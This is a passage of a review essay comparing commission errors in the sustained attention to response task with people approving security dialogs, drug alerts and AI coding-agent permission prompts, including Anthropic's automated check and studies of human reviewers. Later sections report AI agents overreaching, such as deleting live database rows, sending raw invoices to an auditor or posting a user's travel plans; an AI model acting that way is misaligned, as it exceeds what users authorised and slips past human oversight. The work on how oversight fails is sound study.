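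On at least some trials, people had begun to process the meaning of the outer digits before they pressed. When 90% of trials were go trials, people were about 22 milliseconds slower to press if the outer digits called for withholding. The delay was 35 milliseconds when only half the trials were go trials. Bedi had expected the outer digits to make no difference to speed in the 90% condition, because people would press as soon as something appeared.

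The outer digits affected errors too. Across the four proportions of go trials, people pressed on 37% of no-go trials when the outer digits called for a press and 27% when they called for withholding. When 90% of trials were go trials, the difference was still almost nine percentage points. Some commission errors therefore depended on the digits shown, so people must have taken in something from the screen when they made them.

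The wrong presses were equally fast with both kinds of outer digit. This would make sense if the appearance of the row started the press and the digits mainly affected whether people stopped it. Bedi thinks people probably extract the meaning of the outer digits automatically, without paying attention to them. If so, a person could also partly register a 3 while thinking about something else. The experiment is good evidence against complete decoupling on every error trial, but it can't show that people were attending to the task.

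### Can both explanations be right?

Seli argued in 2016 that lapses of attention and failures of motor control can both cause errors. In the race model, both contribute to the same error when an inattentive person recognises the no-go digit too late to stop. Delaying the press would prevent this error even if the person still wasn't paying full attention.

Bedi accepts part of this. He concludes that people press wrongly because they respond to a sudden change before they have classified the digit, and he attributes the error to motor control. But he allows that inattention may make it harder to hold back. Someone defending the lapse view could accept his account of how the press happens and still say that better attention would have prevented it.

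*Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is likely* (Shelat and Giesbrecht, 2025) is the most direct reply to the mask experiment. Shelat and Giesbrecht agree that commission errors can have other causes, but they dispute the claim in Bedi and colleagues' title that decoupling is unlikely. They rely on two earlier studies that measured how well people processed what they saw.

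In the first, from 2008, Smallwood and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp and examined the P300, a positive voltage change that appears about 300 milliseconds or more after a task-relevant stimulus. Many researchers think it reflects how much processing capacity a person gives the stimulus. The P300 was smaller when people pressed wrongly than when they correctly withheld, and smaller when they reported unrelated thoughts than when they reported being on task. Shelat and Giesbrecht add that the reductions before errors and before reports of mind-wandering were correlated, which suggests that the two have something in common.

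The difference in brain activity between errors and correct withholdings is hard to interpret, because stopping a movement produces its own activity at about the same time. Activity before an error doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that attention had already weakened. But a smaller brain response to a digit doesn't mean the person failed to identify it.

The second study, published by deBettencourt and colleagues in 2019, added a memory test to a modified SART. People sometimes had to report the colours they had seen on the previous trial, and they remembered fewer after a wrong press on a rare trial than after a correct response. The error itself might have disturbed their memory, so the researchers ran further experiments that tested memory only after frequent trials. They used changes in each person's response times to predict when attention was poor, and again found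 evidence of poorer memory at those moments.

This is good evidence that attention fluctuates during the task and that people store less of what they see when their attention is poor. It is weaker evidence about whether they register the digit 3, because someone can recognise what kind of stimulus is on the screen without remembering its colour. It also doesn't show what proportion of commission errors come from these fluctuations.

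The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Bedi and colleagues accept that decoupling may sometimes occur during the SART, but think it's much rarer than commission errors. Shelat and Giesbrecht think decoupling is likely, but they too want researchers to stop relying on commission errors to measure lapses.

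## What speeding and wandering thoughts before an error show

Delaying the press changes what happens in the fraction of a second after the digit appears. If attention drifts for several seconds, as the lapse view holds, people should show signs of it earlier, in how fast they press before an error and what they are thinking about.

### Faster before an error, slower after it

Robertson and colleagues' healthy controls pressed 49 milliseconds faster over the four presses before an error than over the four before a correct withholding. Jackson, Weinstein and Balota (2013), in *Can mind-wandering be timeless?*, also found that people sped up over the four trials before an error, and the effect was large by the usual conventions (partial eta squared 0.23). Their volunteers were online workers who did the SART wherever they liked, so the pattern isn't limited to laboratories.

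The gap can be much smaller. In *Post-error action control is neurobehaviorally modulated under conditions of constant speeded response*, 22 people doing a fast go/no-go task took an average of 271 milliseconds to respond on the trial before an error and 281 on the trial before a correctly withheld press. People also speed up slightly before errors in tasks that never require them to withhold a press. *How to measure post-error slowing* compares the response just before an error with the one three responses earlier. The response just before the error was 4 milliseconds faster when people sorted words from non-words, and 10 milliseconds faster when they responded to a symbol while ignoring its neighbours.

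The measured slowing after an error depends on the baseline. In the word task, people slowed by 37 milliseconds compared with the response just before the error, but by only 26 milliseconds compared with a more general baseline. The first figure is larger because people respond unusually fast just before an error. Even after slowing, Robertson and colleagues' controls were 14 milliseconds faster than they had been before a correct withholding, so they may just have been returning to their usual speed.

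In the fast go/no-go task, people didn't slow down until their second press after an error, which took 306 milliseconds, compared with 259 for the first. The second press after a correct withholding took 291, so only about 15 milliseconds of the slowing was specific to errors. *Foreshadowing of Performance Accuracy by Event-Related Potentials* reports a much larger effect. In a task with rare lures, its 19 participants slowed by 92 milliseconds after an error, compared with an average response time of 268.

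### Why all three views predict speeding

On the lapse view, people speed up because they have stopped reading the digits and are pressing in rhythm, and they slow down when the error brings their attention back. In Peebles and Bothell's two-strategy model, a run of correct clicks makes clicking without checking more likely, and an error makes it less likely.

The stopping account can explain speeding without any change in attention or strategy. In the race model, people make errors mostly when the go process is quick. If their speed drifts a little, so that quick trials tend to cluster, they will also press quickly just before an error. For the typical person in the earlier race example, the go process averages about 331 milliseconds on trials with an error and 411 on trials with a correct withholding. If speed on the no-go trial correlates at 0.3 with speed on the trials just before it,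 presses before an error should be 0.3 × 80, or 24, milliseconds faster than presses before a correct withholding. That is about half the gap among Robertson and colleagues' controls, and a correlation of 0.6 would produce nearly all of it.

We therefore can't distinguish between the three views from speeding before an error or slowing afterwards. One further test is whether people slow down less after errors when their minds are wandering, as they should if slowing means that attention has returned to the task. *Single‐Unit Activity in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe Reflects Reduced Error Monitoring* (2026) reports no significant difference in the main analysis (p = 0.23). People did slow down less during mind-wandering when the researchers analysed only the last 8 or 10 seconds, but not the last 14 or 16. The averages were very uncertain, with standard errors mostly above 50 milliseconds,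 so this is weak evidence.

### Asking people what they were thinking

Thought probes interrupt people during the task, so they don't have to remember several minutes of thoughts, as the students in Wilson and colleagues' study had to. According to Murphy and colleagues, Smallwood and colleagues found in 2004 that SART performance was related to mind-wandering whether people reported it during the task or afterwards. People also reported more mind-wandering when the digits came more slowly.

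In *Conducting the Train of Thought*, McVay and Kane (2009) put thought probes straight after no-go trials. People who reported more mind-wandering made more errors, and mind-wandering explained part of the link between low working memory capacity and errors. In a later experiment with 288 people, McVay and Kane gave some the usual go/no-go task and others a vigilance version. People who reported more off-task thought made more errors and more very slow responses.

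These results mostly compare people with each other. Someone who doesn't care about the experiment might both daydream more and press more carelessly, without the daydreams causing the errors. *Phenomenology of future-oriented mind-wandering episodes* made a more informative comparison, between different moments in the same person, for 67 people. The table gives their averages, with effect sizes calculated from the published t-values. Each effect size is the average change within a person divided by the standard deviation of those changes.

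| | Mind-wandering | Other reports | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission errors | 38.5% | 32.0% | 0.31 |
| Go response time | 353 ms | 346 ms | 0.43 |
| Variability of response times, relative to their average | 21.7% | 20.1% | 0.38 |

People who reported more mind-wandering also made more errors overall, with a correlation of 0.30, so the link appears between people as well as within the same person.

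But the difference is too small for mind-wandering to explain most errors. People reported mind-wandering on 31% of probes, so even if it caused the whole difference of 6.5 percentage points, eliminating it would reduce the overall error rate by only about 2 points, from 34% to 32%. The lapse view could still explain many of the remaining errors, because people who said they weren't mind-wandering may have been distracted by a noise, lost track of the goal, or had a lapse they didn't notice.

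### Do people press faster when their minds wander?

The response times in the table count against treating fast presses as a sign of mind-wandering, because people responded 7 milliseconds slower before they reported it. McVay and Kane found the opposite. Christoff, Gordon and colleagues (2009), in *Experience sampling during fMRI reveals default network and executive system contributions*, found no significant difference in speed.

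Christoff and colleagues had 15 students do a slow SART in a brain scanner, with one digit every two seconds and a 3 on only 5% of trials. They interrupted each student 96 times, at unpredictable moments, and asked them to rate where their attention had been on a seven-point scale from "completely on task" to "completely off task". The students then rated how aware they had been of where their attention was.

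In Christoff and colleagues' study, students said they were off task on 43% of probes. They made more errors in the ten seconds before those reports, with an effect size of about 0.6. This difference is based on very few trials, because each ten-second period contained only about five digits. If the 3s were evenly spread, each student saw only about ten of them in the off-task periods.

Smallwood, McSpadden and Schooler reported in 2007 that mind-wandering disrupts performance more when people haven't noticed it. Christoff and colleagues found no significant difference in errors or speed between off-task periods that students had noticed and those they hadn't, but with so few trials they could easily have missed a real difference.

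The choice of a probe's questions and answers also matters. Researchers disagree about whether worrying about one's performance counts as on task, off task or neither. Jackson and colleagues found that even adding an answer for thoughts about neither the past nor the future changed how people performed on the SART, so probes can affect the behaviour that researchers want to explain. *The Relative Accuracy of Different Methods for Measuring Mind Wandering Subtypes*, a systematic review from 2025, lists a study by Kane and colleagues that compared four kinds of probe in 1,108 students.

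### Brain activity before an error

Researchers can use brain scans to look for lapses without relying only on what people say. Christoff and colleagues examined the default network, a group of brain regions often more active when a person has no demanding task. Several of its main regions were more active in the ten seconds before off-task reports than before on-task reports. Activity was also higher in the ten seconds before errors in the part of the network at the front of the brain, near the midline. The error that followed can't have caused this activity, but an earlier error might have.

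This supports the idea that attention had already changed before some errors, but brain activity before errors only partly matched activity before off-task reports. Regions involved in controlling attention and behaviour were also more active before off-task reports, but Christoff and colleagues did not find this before errors. Parts of the visual cortex were more active before errors, which is surprising if people had stopped processing the display, though they may have been picturing something else.

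Christoff and colleagues warn against inferring a kind of thought from activity in a brain region, because the same region can be involved in several kinds. *Neural Correlates of Ongoing Conscious Experience* again links the default network to thoughts unrelated to the task and to thoughts that don't depend on what a person is seeing or hearing. But Kucyi, Esterman and colleagues (2016), in *Spontaneous default network activity reflects behavioral variability independent of mind-wandering*, found that the network's activity is related to how steadily people perform, even apart from mind-wandering. So default-network activity before an error doesn't by itself show that the person was daydreaming.

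### When the error causes the thought

Errors may also cause wandering thoughts, as Wilson and colleagues recognised. Someone who mistakenly presses for a 3 may give up on doing well and start thinking about lunch. If a probe then appears, the researcher will record an error followed by a report of wandering thoughts.

McVay and Kane's probes are open to this problem because they came straight after no-go trials. A person who had just made an error might also infer that their mind had wandered, and report that. Christoff and colleagues' unpredictable probes reduce the problem but don't remove it. The researchers counted errors in the ten seconds before a probe, and an error eight seconds earlier could have started the thoughts that the student reported. Their scans of the seconds before an error are better evidence about the order of events than the reports.

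William Helton's group has found no reliable link between errors and thoughts in some experiments. In one, 18 people did a version of the SART once a week for four weeks and filled in a questionnaire about their thoughts. People made more errors in sessions where they responded faster. But their errors weren't related to thoughts about the task or to unrelated thoughts, whether the researchers compared different people or the same person's sessions. The researchers concluded that errors may be a better measure of motor control and response strategy than of perceptual decoupling.

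This counts against a strong link between mind-wandering and errors. But with 18 people, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.47 to be significant, so one of 0.30, like that among the 67 people above, would usually go undetected. Neither the questionnaire nor Wilson and colleagues' ratings can link thoughts to particular errors.

### Correcting errors for speed

To correct for speed, Seli and colleagues calculate how many errors they would expect at each person's speed and treat only the rest as a sign of inattention. Among the 108 students who also pressed in time with a tone, those who responded more slowly in the SART kept time slightly worse, with a correlation of 0.09 between response time and uneven timing. If e stands for errors, t for response time and v for uneven timing, the corrected correlation is

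$$\frac{r_{ev} - r_{tv}r_{et}}{\sqrt{1-r_{et}^2}} = \frac{0.13 - (0.09)(-0.77)}{\sqrt{1-0.77^2}} \approx 0.31$$

The correction removes about 59% of the variation in error scores (0.77² ≈ 0.59). The remaining variation accounts for about 10% of the differences in timing, a link that is real but not strong. It could come from carelessness in both tasks rather than from attention. Seli and colleagues compared the corrected scores with rhythm-keeping, not with what the students said they were thinking, so the result doesn't show that corrected errors track mind-wandering.

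For comparisons between conditions, they propose an analysis of covariance, which estimates how many errors each group would have made at the same speed. They used it to reanalyse their 2012 experiment, in which 60 students were asked to be accurate and to respond either quickly or slowly. The quick group averaged 351 milliseconds and made errors on 45% of no-go trials, compared with 438 milliseconds and 32% for the slow group. After the correction for speed, the difference in errors was no longer significant (p = 0.31). In another experiment, 48 students did the SART with both written and spoken digits. The students averaged 432 milliseconds with spoken digits and made errors on 34% of no-go trials, compared with 367 milliseconds and 40% with written digits. This difference in errors was also not significant after the correction (p = 0.21).

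They also used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the instructions' effect came from speed. Slower responses accounted for a reduction of about 16 percentage points, slightly more than the 13 points observed. This makes sense, because the instructions were meant to change speed. It is harder to know how to treat speed when comparing groups whose speeds differ for unknown reasons.

Suppose tired people respond in 330 milliseconds on average and make errors on 50% of no-go trials, while rested people respond in 380 milliseconds and make errors on 35%. Suppose also that within each group, people who respond 10 milliseconds faster make 3 percentage points more errors. The 50-millisecond difference in speed then predicts the whole 15-point difference in errors, so correcting for speed reduces the difference in errors to zero. That correction is right if the tired people were hurrying to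 finish the task, but wrong if they had stopped reading the digits and were tapping in rhythm.

The mixed results on speed and mind-wandering reduce this worry somewhat. If people don't reliably press faster when their minds wander, correcting for speed shouldn't remove much of the mind-wandering they report. But people may not report the blank, rhythmic state most likely to make them fast, in which they press without reading. The correction also assumes a linear relation between speed and errors, which doesn't fit the errors that Seli, Cheyne and Smilek found with unusually slow responses.

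### Uneven response times

Response-time variability may be a better sign of lapses than average speed. Researchers often measure it with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a person's response times divided by their average. Among the 67 people described above, this coefficient correlated at 0.37 with reports of mind-wandering. The table shows that it was also higher when a person's mind was wandering than when it wasn't.

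The coefficient of variation rises when people speed up, even if the standard deviation of their response times stays the same. Someone with an average response time of 350 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 70 has a coefficient of 20%. If their average falls to 323 milliseconds and the standard deviation doesn't change, the coefficient rises to 21.7%, about the same increase as with mind-wandering. Speeding can't explain the mind-wandering result, though, because people were slightly slower when their minds wandered.

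But response times can vary without inattention. In the two-strategy model, people switch between clicking quickly and checking more slowly, so their response times vary even if they are always watching the screen. Variability also rises when people speed up before an error and slow down after it. To show that variability is a sign of a lapse, researchers would need to measure it before errors and compare it with variability in equally fast stretches that ended with a correctly withheld response. In the three-state model of Cheyne and colleagues, variability is a sign of only the shallowest kind of disengagement, so even if the comparison found a difference, the measure would miss some lapses.

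### Errors over a longer session

If people's attention gets worse during a long session, they should make more errors even if they don't press faster. Robertson and colleagues saw no reliable change over four minutes, but in *Modulation in background music influences sustained attention* (Woods, Hewett and colleagues, 2019), commission errors among 297 online workers rose from 18% to 24% over about 15 minutes. The researchers describe this increase as the beginning of mind-wandering or a failure of sustained attention.

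Their design differed from the usual SART in ways that could have affected the results. People listened to music throughout, because the researchers were testing a company's method of altering music to aid concentration. They could also stop whenever they liked, and half had left after 20 minutes. People who stayed were probably more willing to do the task, so the rise might be larger among people who have to continue.

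The workers earned one cent for each correct response and lost ten cents for each commission error. One error therefore wiped out what they could earn in about 11.5 seconds, far more than the loss of about two seconds at which fast pressing stopped being sensible in the earlier calculation. The task also ran at a fixed pace, so they earned nothing extra by pressing sooner. They still pressed on about one no-go trial in five. This is below the usual 30 to 50%, which may be because of the fine, although there was no group without one for comparison. A deliberate preference for speed seems unlikely to explain all these errors.

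Woods and colleagues' results don't show whether people were also pressing faster by the end. Robison's volunteers made more errors but pressed more slowly as the task went on, and *Experimental induction of state rumination* reports the same pattern. In one of its four conditions, errors rose from 51% to 59% between two blocks while go responses slowed from 377 to 390 milliseconds. The experiment was designed to make people dwell on their concerns, which may have contributed to this pattern. But a growing preference for speed can't easily explain why people made more errors while pressing more slowly.

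### Predicting a single error

Average differences before errors don't mean that anyone can predict when a particular person will make one. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *An Effective Entropy-assisted Mindwandering Detection System with EEG Signals*, tried to detect mind-wandering from electrical activity recorded at the scalp. Participants did a SART with letters and withheld their response to C. After every 25 letters, they answered the question "What was in your mind just now?" and then rated how focused they had been from 1 to 7. The researchers trained a computer program to predict these ratings from the previous ten seconds of brain activity.

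When the researchers tested the program on people whose data it hadn't seen, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one period that a person rated as focused and one rated as wandering, it would tell which was which a little over 70% of the time. These results exclude 21 people who always gave the same kind of rating. The program predicted ratings, not errors, and it used brain activity from well after any commission error, because the letter C appeared at least 20 seconds before each probe.

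*Characterization of mind wandering using fNIRS* reports an attempt to tell errors from correct withholdings by using near-infrared light to measure changes in blood oxygen in the brain. Only 11 people had made enough errors to be included. The program was right 56% of the time on average, recognising 52% of errors and 62% of correct withholdings. If a person makes an error on one no-go trial in three, an alarm with those detection rates would be right only about 41% of the times it went off.

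## What has been measured about approval clicks

Long before AI agents began asking for permission, computer users were clicking through licence agreements and security warnings, and doctors were overriding alerts about the drugs they prescribed. Most studies of these clicks record which button a person chose, but not what the person was looking at or thinking, so we learn more from them about how often people approve than about why.

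### Consent dialogs and browser warnings

For *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People consented less often when the request was polite or the button text indicated that the decision was voluntary, and more often the more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement. Böhme and Köpsell used response times and visits to the online help to separate careful answers from automatic ones. They suggest that people have become so used to licence agreements that they blindly accept anything that resembles one.

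If so, people bring the response from other software and may accept the first request they see in a new program. But this is an inference, because the experiment varied the dialog and not how many licences people had accepted before. People may also have mistakenly assumed from the look of the dialog that they had to accept it to use the tool, in which case habit would not explain their clicks.

People ignore computer warnings less often than is sometimes claimed. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers more than 25 million browser warnings in everyday use. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For insecure connections, they continued past a third of Firefox's warnings and 70% of Chrome's. The two browsers have different users, but a gap that large probably also reflects how the warnings looked and how many clicks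 it took to get past them. Even Chrome's 70% is lower than the figure in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, where Wang, Li and Tian (2026) write that users click through more than 90% of browser warnings about insecure connections without reading them.

### When a familiar dialog changes

A closer parallel to the SART is a dialog that shows something new after people have answered it many times. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested designs meant to make people notice the important part of a dialog. Some only highlighted that part. Others also disabled the risky button until the person had waited a few seconds, retyped the important text or moved the mouse across it.

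In their first two experiments, the researchers asked online workers to review three games, without mentioning security. The researchers secretly ran the website that hosted the third game. In one experiment, a dialog on the site asked people to install software, in some cases from "Miicr0s0ft Corporation". In the other, the dialog asked for permissions for the game, in some cases for access to every file on the computer. The best dialog designs reduced the share of people who chose the less safe option by up to half. Each person saw only one of these dialogs, so repetition during the experiment can't explain why people overlooked the clues.

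Afterwards, the researchers asked people what the important text had said. If someone had noticed the clue and gone ahead anyway, the researchers asked why. These questions are a simple way to separate people who didn't read the dialog from people who read it and accepted the risk, but few studies of approval clicks include them.

The third experiment added repetition by having people answer the same dialog many times while one part of it contained nothing useful. That part then changed to show information they needed to choose correctly. People who saw the better designs were two to three times as likely to notice the change the first time it appeared. Because everyone had answered the dialog many times before the change, the researchers couldn't tell how much the repetition had reduced people's chance of noticing it.

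In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with some groups that had seen fewer repetitions. They report that with an ordinary dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to a change in its text to about a third. Designs that delayed people's answers helped, but some of them worked less well after more repetition. Only two designs did not become less effective, and both forced people to interact with the text that changed.

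This is the best evidence here that repetition itself makes people miss a change, because the researchers controlled how much repetition each group got. The two designs that remained effective also hint at the cause. A delay gives people time to stop a click they have started, but it doesn't make them look at the text. If people had been reading the text but clicking too soon, any reasonably long delay should have worked. More likely, many had stopped reading that part of the dialog, which had been useless until then.

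Ignoring useless text isn't obviously a mistake. People doing the SART know from the start that a 3 will appear and what to do when it does. But someone who has seen the same irrelevant line twenty times has good reason to skip it, because catching a change would take the effort of checking the line each time, and they have no reason to expect a change.

### Fading attention and overridden drug alerts

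People might also dismiss repeated warnings because the brain responds to them less and less. CIO (2017) reported a conference talk by Anthony Vance of Brigham Young University, who thinks people become conditioned to dismiss even the most serious alerts. He recommended small but noticeable changes in how alerts look.

The following year Vance and colleagues published *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, which combined brain scans with eye tracking over a five-day working week. People's attention to the warnings fell with repeated viewing and partly recovered overnight. It fell much less when the warnings kept changing appearance. In a separate three-week experiment, people received permission warnings as they installed apps on their own phones. They heeded the warnings less and less, but those whose warnings changed appearance remained more careful.

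The brain scans show habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps appearing. This differs from a habit, in which a familiar cue comes to trigger a response. A person can stop noticing a warning without having learned to click anything in particular. Their next action depends on what they were already inclined to do, and with an approval prompt that is usually to continue with their work. The phone experiment is more useful here because it measured what people chose. But people who had installed several apps without harm may also have decided that the warnings weren't worth heeding.

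Researchers have applied the idea of habit more directly to drug alerts. When a doctor prescribes a medicine, hospital software may warn about an allergy or an interaction with another drug, and the doctor can override the warning. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Hospitals often treat a high override rate as a sign that the alerts are irrelevant, which assumes that doctors read the alerts before overriding them.

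*Alert override as a habitual behavior* (Baysari and colleagues, 2017) proposes that doctors who receive too many alerts come to override them automatically, in response to cues in their surroundings and with little conscious intention. This fits the definition of a habit, and doctors have years to form one. But the article argues from evidence consistent with habit, and reports no experiment that made overriding suddenly undesirable to see whether doctors continued. A doctor who has learned that nearly all alerts are irrelevant might skip them deliberately, and the override rate would be just as high.

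### A dangerous command among routine ones

The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most of these prompts by default on several of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in support of the change.

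The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Once in each session, an approval prompt showed an obviously dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

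Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

With so many testers, chance can't have affected the overall figure much. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11.5 to 15.7%. Interpreting the figure is harder, mainly because the company published the study to justify a decision about its own product, and poor human performance strengthens the case for replacing people. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but the announcement leaves out details that would help explain them.

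### How much repetition can explain

The share of testers who refused the dangerous command fell from 17% early in a session to 5% later, close to the threefold drop that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues found in 2014. Repetition may explain both drops, but the later decline accounts for only about 36 of the 910 unsafe approvals, or 4%. If all 1,053 testers had refused at the early rate, about 179 would have refused instead of 143. Even among testers who had already answered 50 prompts, most would probably have approved the command if it had come early.

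However, the early group may have already answered some prompts before the dangerous command, and Anthropic doesn't report how many. Within a minute of starting the SART, people find it hard to withhold the press, so ten harmless requests might be enough to make someone stop reading. An experimenter could check this by making the dangerous command the first prompt for some testers. Professional testers may also have had years of practice at clicking through dialogs, as the users of the privacy tool perhaps did.

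The decline itself may not be an effect of repetition either, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the position of the dangerous command was random. Suppose half of the testers are careful and refuse the command 29% of the time, and the other half are hasty and refuse it 5% of the time. Together they would refuse it 17% of the time. If only the hasty testers get through more than 50 prompts, the refusal rate after that point would be 5%, even though nobody had become less careful. Real testers won't divide so neatly, but hasty people probably do answer more prompts.

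Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so we know what share of people refused it but not how consistently any one person would refuse such commands. If about one tester in seven would refuse nearly all of them, that would suggest testers differ in knowledge or conscientiousness. If nearly every tester would refuse about one in seven, that would look more like lapses of attention.

### What the testers may have been thinking

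Anthropic reports no response times and didn't interrupt testers to ask what they were thinking, so the 910 approvals could have several causes. Some testers probably didn't read the command. Others may have read it without understanding it, since a command that an expert would clearly recognize as dangerous can look ordinary to someone less experienced. Others may have understood it and approved it because they were in a test environment where nothing of theirs was at risk. Asking testers afterwards what the command was, as Bravo-Lillo and colleagues did in 2013 with the suspicious dialog, would have distinguished the first group from the other two.

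The lack of risk could matter a good deal. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe an experiment by Schechter and colleagues in which people carried out a banking task despite increasingly alarming signs that it wasn't safe. Two-thirds of those playing a role ignored every sign, compared with one-third of those using their own passwords. In another study, many people who ignored a warning said they had felt safe in a laboratory. Developers working on their own code might therefore refuse more often than Anthropic's testers did. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

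The automated check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only six that they refused. It follows that the testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the check blocked (15%) but only six of the 116 that it missed (5%). Anthropic doesn't discuss this difference, which would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. If everyone had clicked without looking and the few refusals were accidents, the two rates should have been about the same. At least some testers must therefore have been responding to what the command was, and commands that were harder for the software were apparently also harder for people.

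Anthropic was more cautious in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. The post reports that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company also concedes that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. So the August result is a comparison with how the hired testers reviewed commands, not with the best a person can do.

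### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic also has data from people doing their own work. It reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. Anthropic attributes the high rate to approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The approval rate is weak evidence for this, because most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve them too. Suppose one request in a hundred is dangerous. Someone who refused all the dangerous ones and someone who refused only 13.6% of them would differ in their overall approval rates by less than one percentage point. The rise from 93 to 97% could mean that people had become less careful, or that the agent had become better at making sensible requests.

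Anthropic contrasts the 97% with how users respond when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task. They reject 39% of these plans. Users may read requests more carefully when they are rare and important, but a plan is also easier to disagree with than a single command. A user may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently, while they would have little reason to object to a command that runs a test. Without knowing how many plans and commands deserved rejection, we can't infer how carefully people read either.

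The figures also leave out many decisions. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version (49.5%) had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and for most of them the rule was broad enough to allow almost anything. 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. The 97% therefore describes the remaining prompts, which were shown mostly to people who had not yet switched them off.

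Another comparison uses sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded each session for harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Serious harm of this kind, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These sessions involved real work, but users chose the approval mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier tasks. The safety systems may also have flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons.

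### Reviewers who took their time

Two preprints from 2026 describe experiments in which unsafe requests were common and people took several seconds over each decision. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, six safe and six unsafe, from an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four kinds of prompt.

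| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

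People who saw the conventional prompt (first row) approved more than half of the unsafe requests, although half of all requests were unsafe and a typical decision took about 16 seconds. In the SART, making half the trials no-go trials removes most of the errors, so many of these volunteers must have been making a different kind of mistake.

In one example from the study, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name. Two-thirds of the unsafe requests were like this, and a person could recognise them as unsafe only by connecting them with earlier steps. Someone who read the conventional prompt with perfect attention, and refused only what it showed to be unsafe, would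 have approved at least 67% of the unsafe requests. The volunteers approved 55%, which is a little better, presumably because some of them refused requests out of suspicion.

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. They approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the full log, compared with 66 with the conventional prompt. Another version organised the same facts by consequence. In the example, it told the reviewer that the attachment was built from raw invoices and would now go to the auditor. People who saw this version approved 29 of 120. After adjustment, their approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the full log, but the 95% credible interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so reorganising the facts may have made no difference.

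Even with the full log, people approved 10 of the 40 unsafe requests in which the problem was visible in the action itself. These are small numbers from volunteers with nothing at stake, but they suggest that people can spend more than half a minute on a request, have the relevant facts on the screen and still approve something they should refuse. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that habituation may become the main danger when unsafe requests are rare, a possibility their design couldn't test.

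In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who don't work in the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions overreached, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. In one group, 34 people had to allow or refuse every action. They allowed 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40.3%, and 94% of the actions the task required.

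Approval rates differed widely between actions. Thirty of the 34 people allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Eleven or 12 people approved each of the other five actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Without the phone call, the average approval rate falls from 40.3% to 32%. Most people would probably consider that call helpful rather than dangerous, so we shouldn't count all the approvals as failures to notice something wrong. The differences between actions show that people were looking at what they approved, since clicks made without reading would have let every action through at about the same rate.

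These people spent an average of 142 seconds in total on the 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. That is more than twenty times as long as a typical SART press. The average doesn't show what happened just before a particular click, and someone might ignore a prompt for seven seconds and then approve it by reflex. But eight seconds is long enough to read a sentence and change one's mind.

In a second group, an automated reviewer handled eight harmless actions and left people to decide on the other ten, including all seven that overreached. Overreaching actions therefore made up 70% of the prompts in the second group, compared with 39% in the first. In the SART, people make far fewer commission errors when no-go digits are more frequent, so if approvals worked the same way, the second group should have refused more of the overreaching actions. They allowed 46% of them, slightly more than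 the first group did. With about 40 people in each group, that increase could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the large improvement seen in the SART. People in the second group may have assumed that the automated reviewer had already removed anything harmful.

A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the agent later asked, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions. Before the simulation began, Yan had also asked people how they would want the agent to handle specific actions. In 56 cases, the agent later asked someone about an overreaching action they had said "never" to, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

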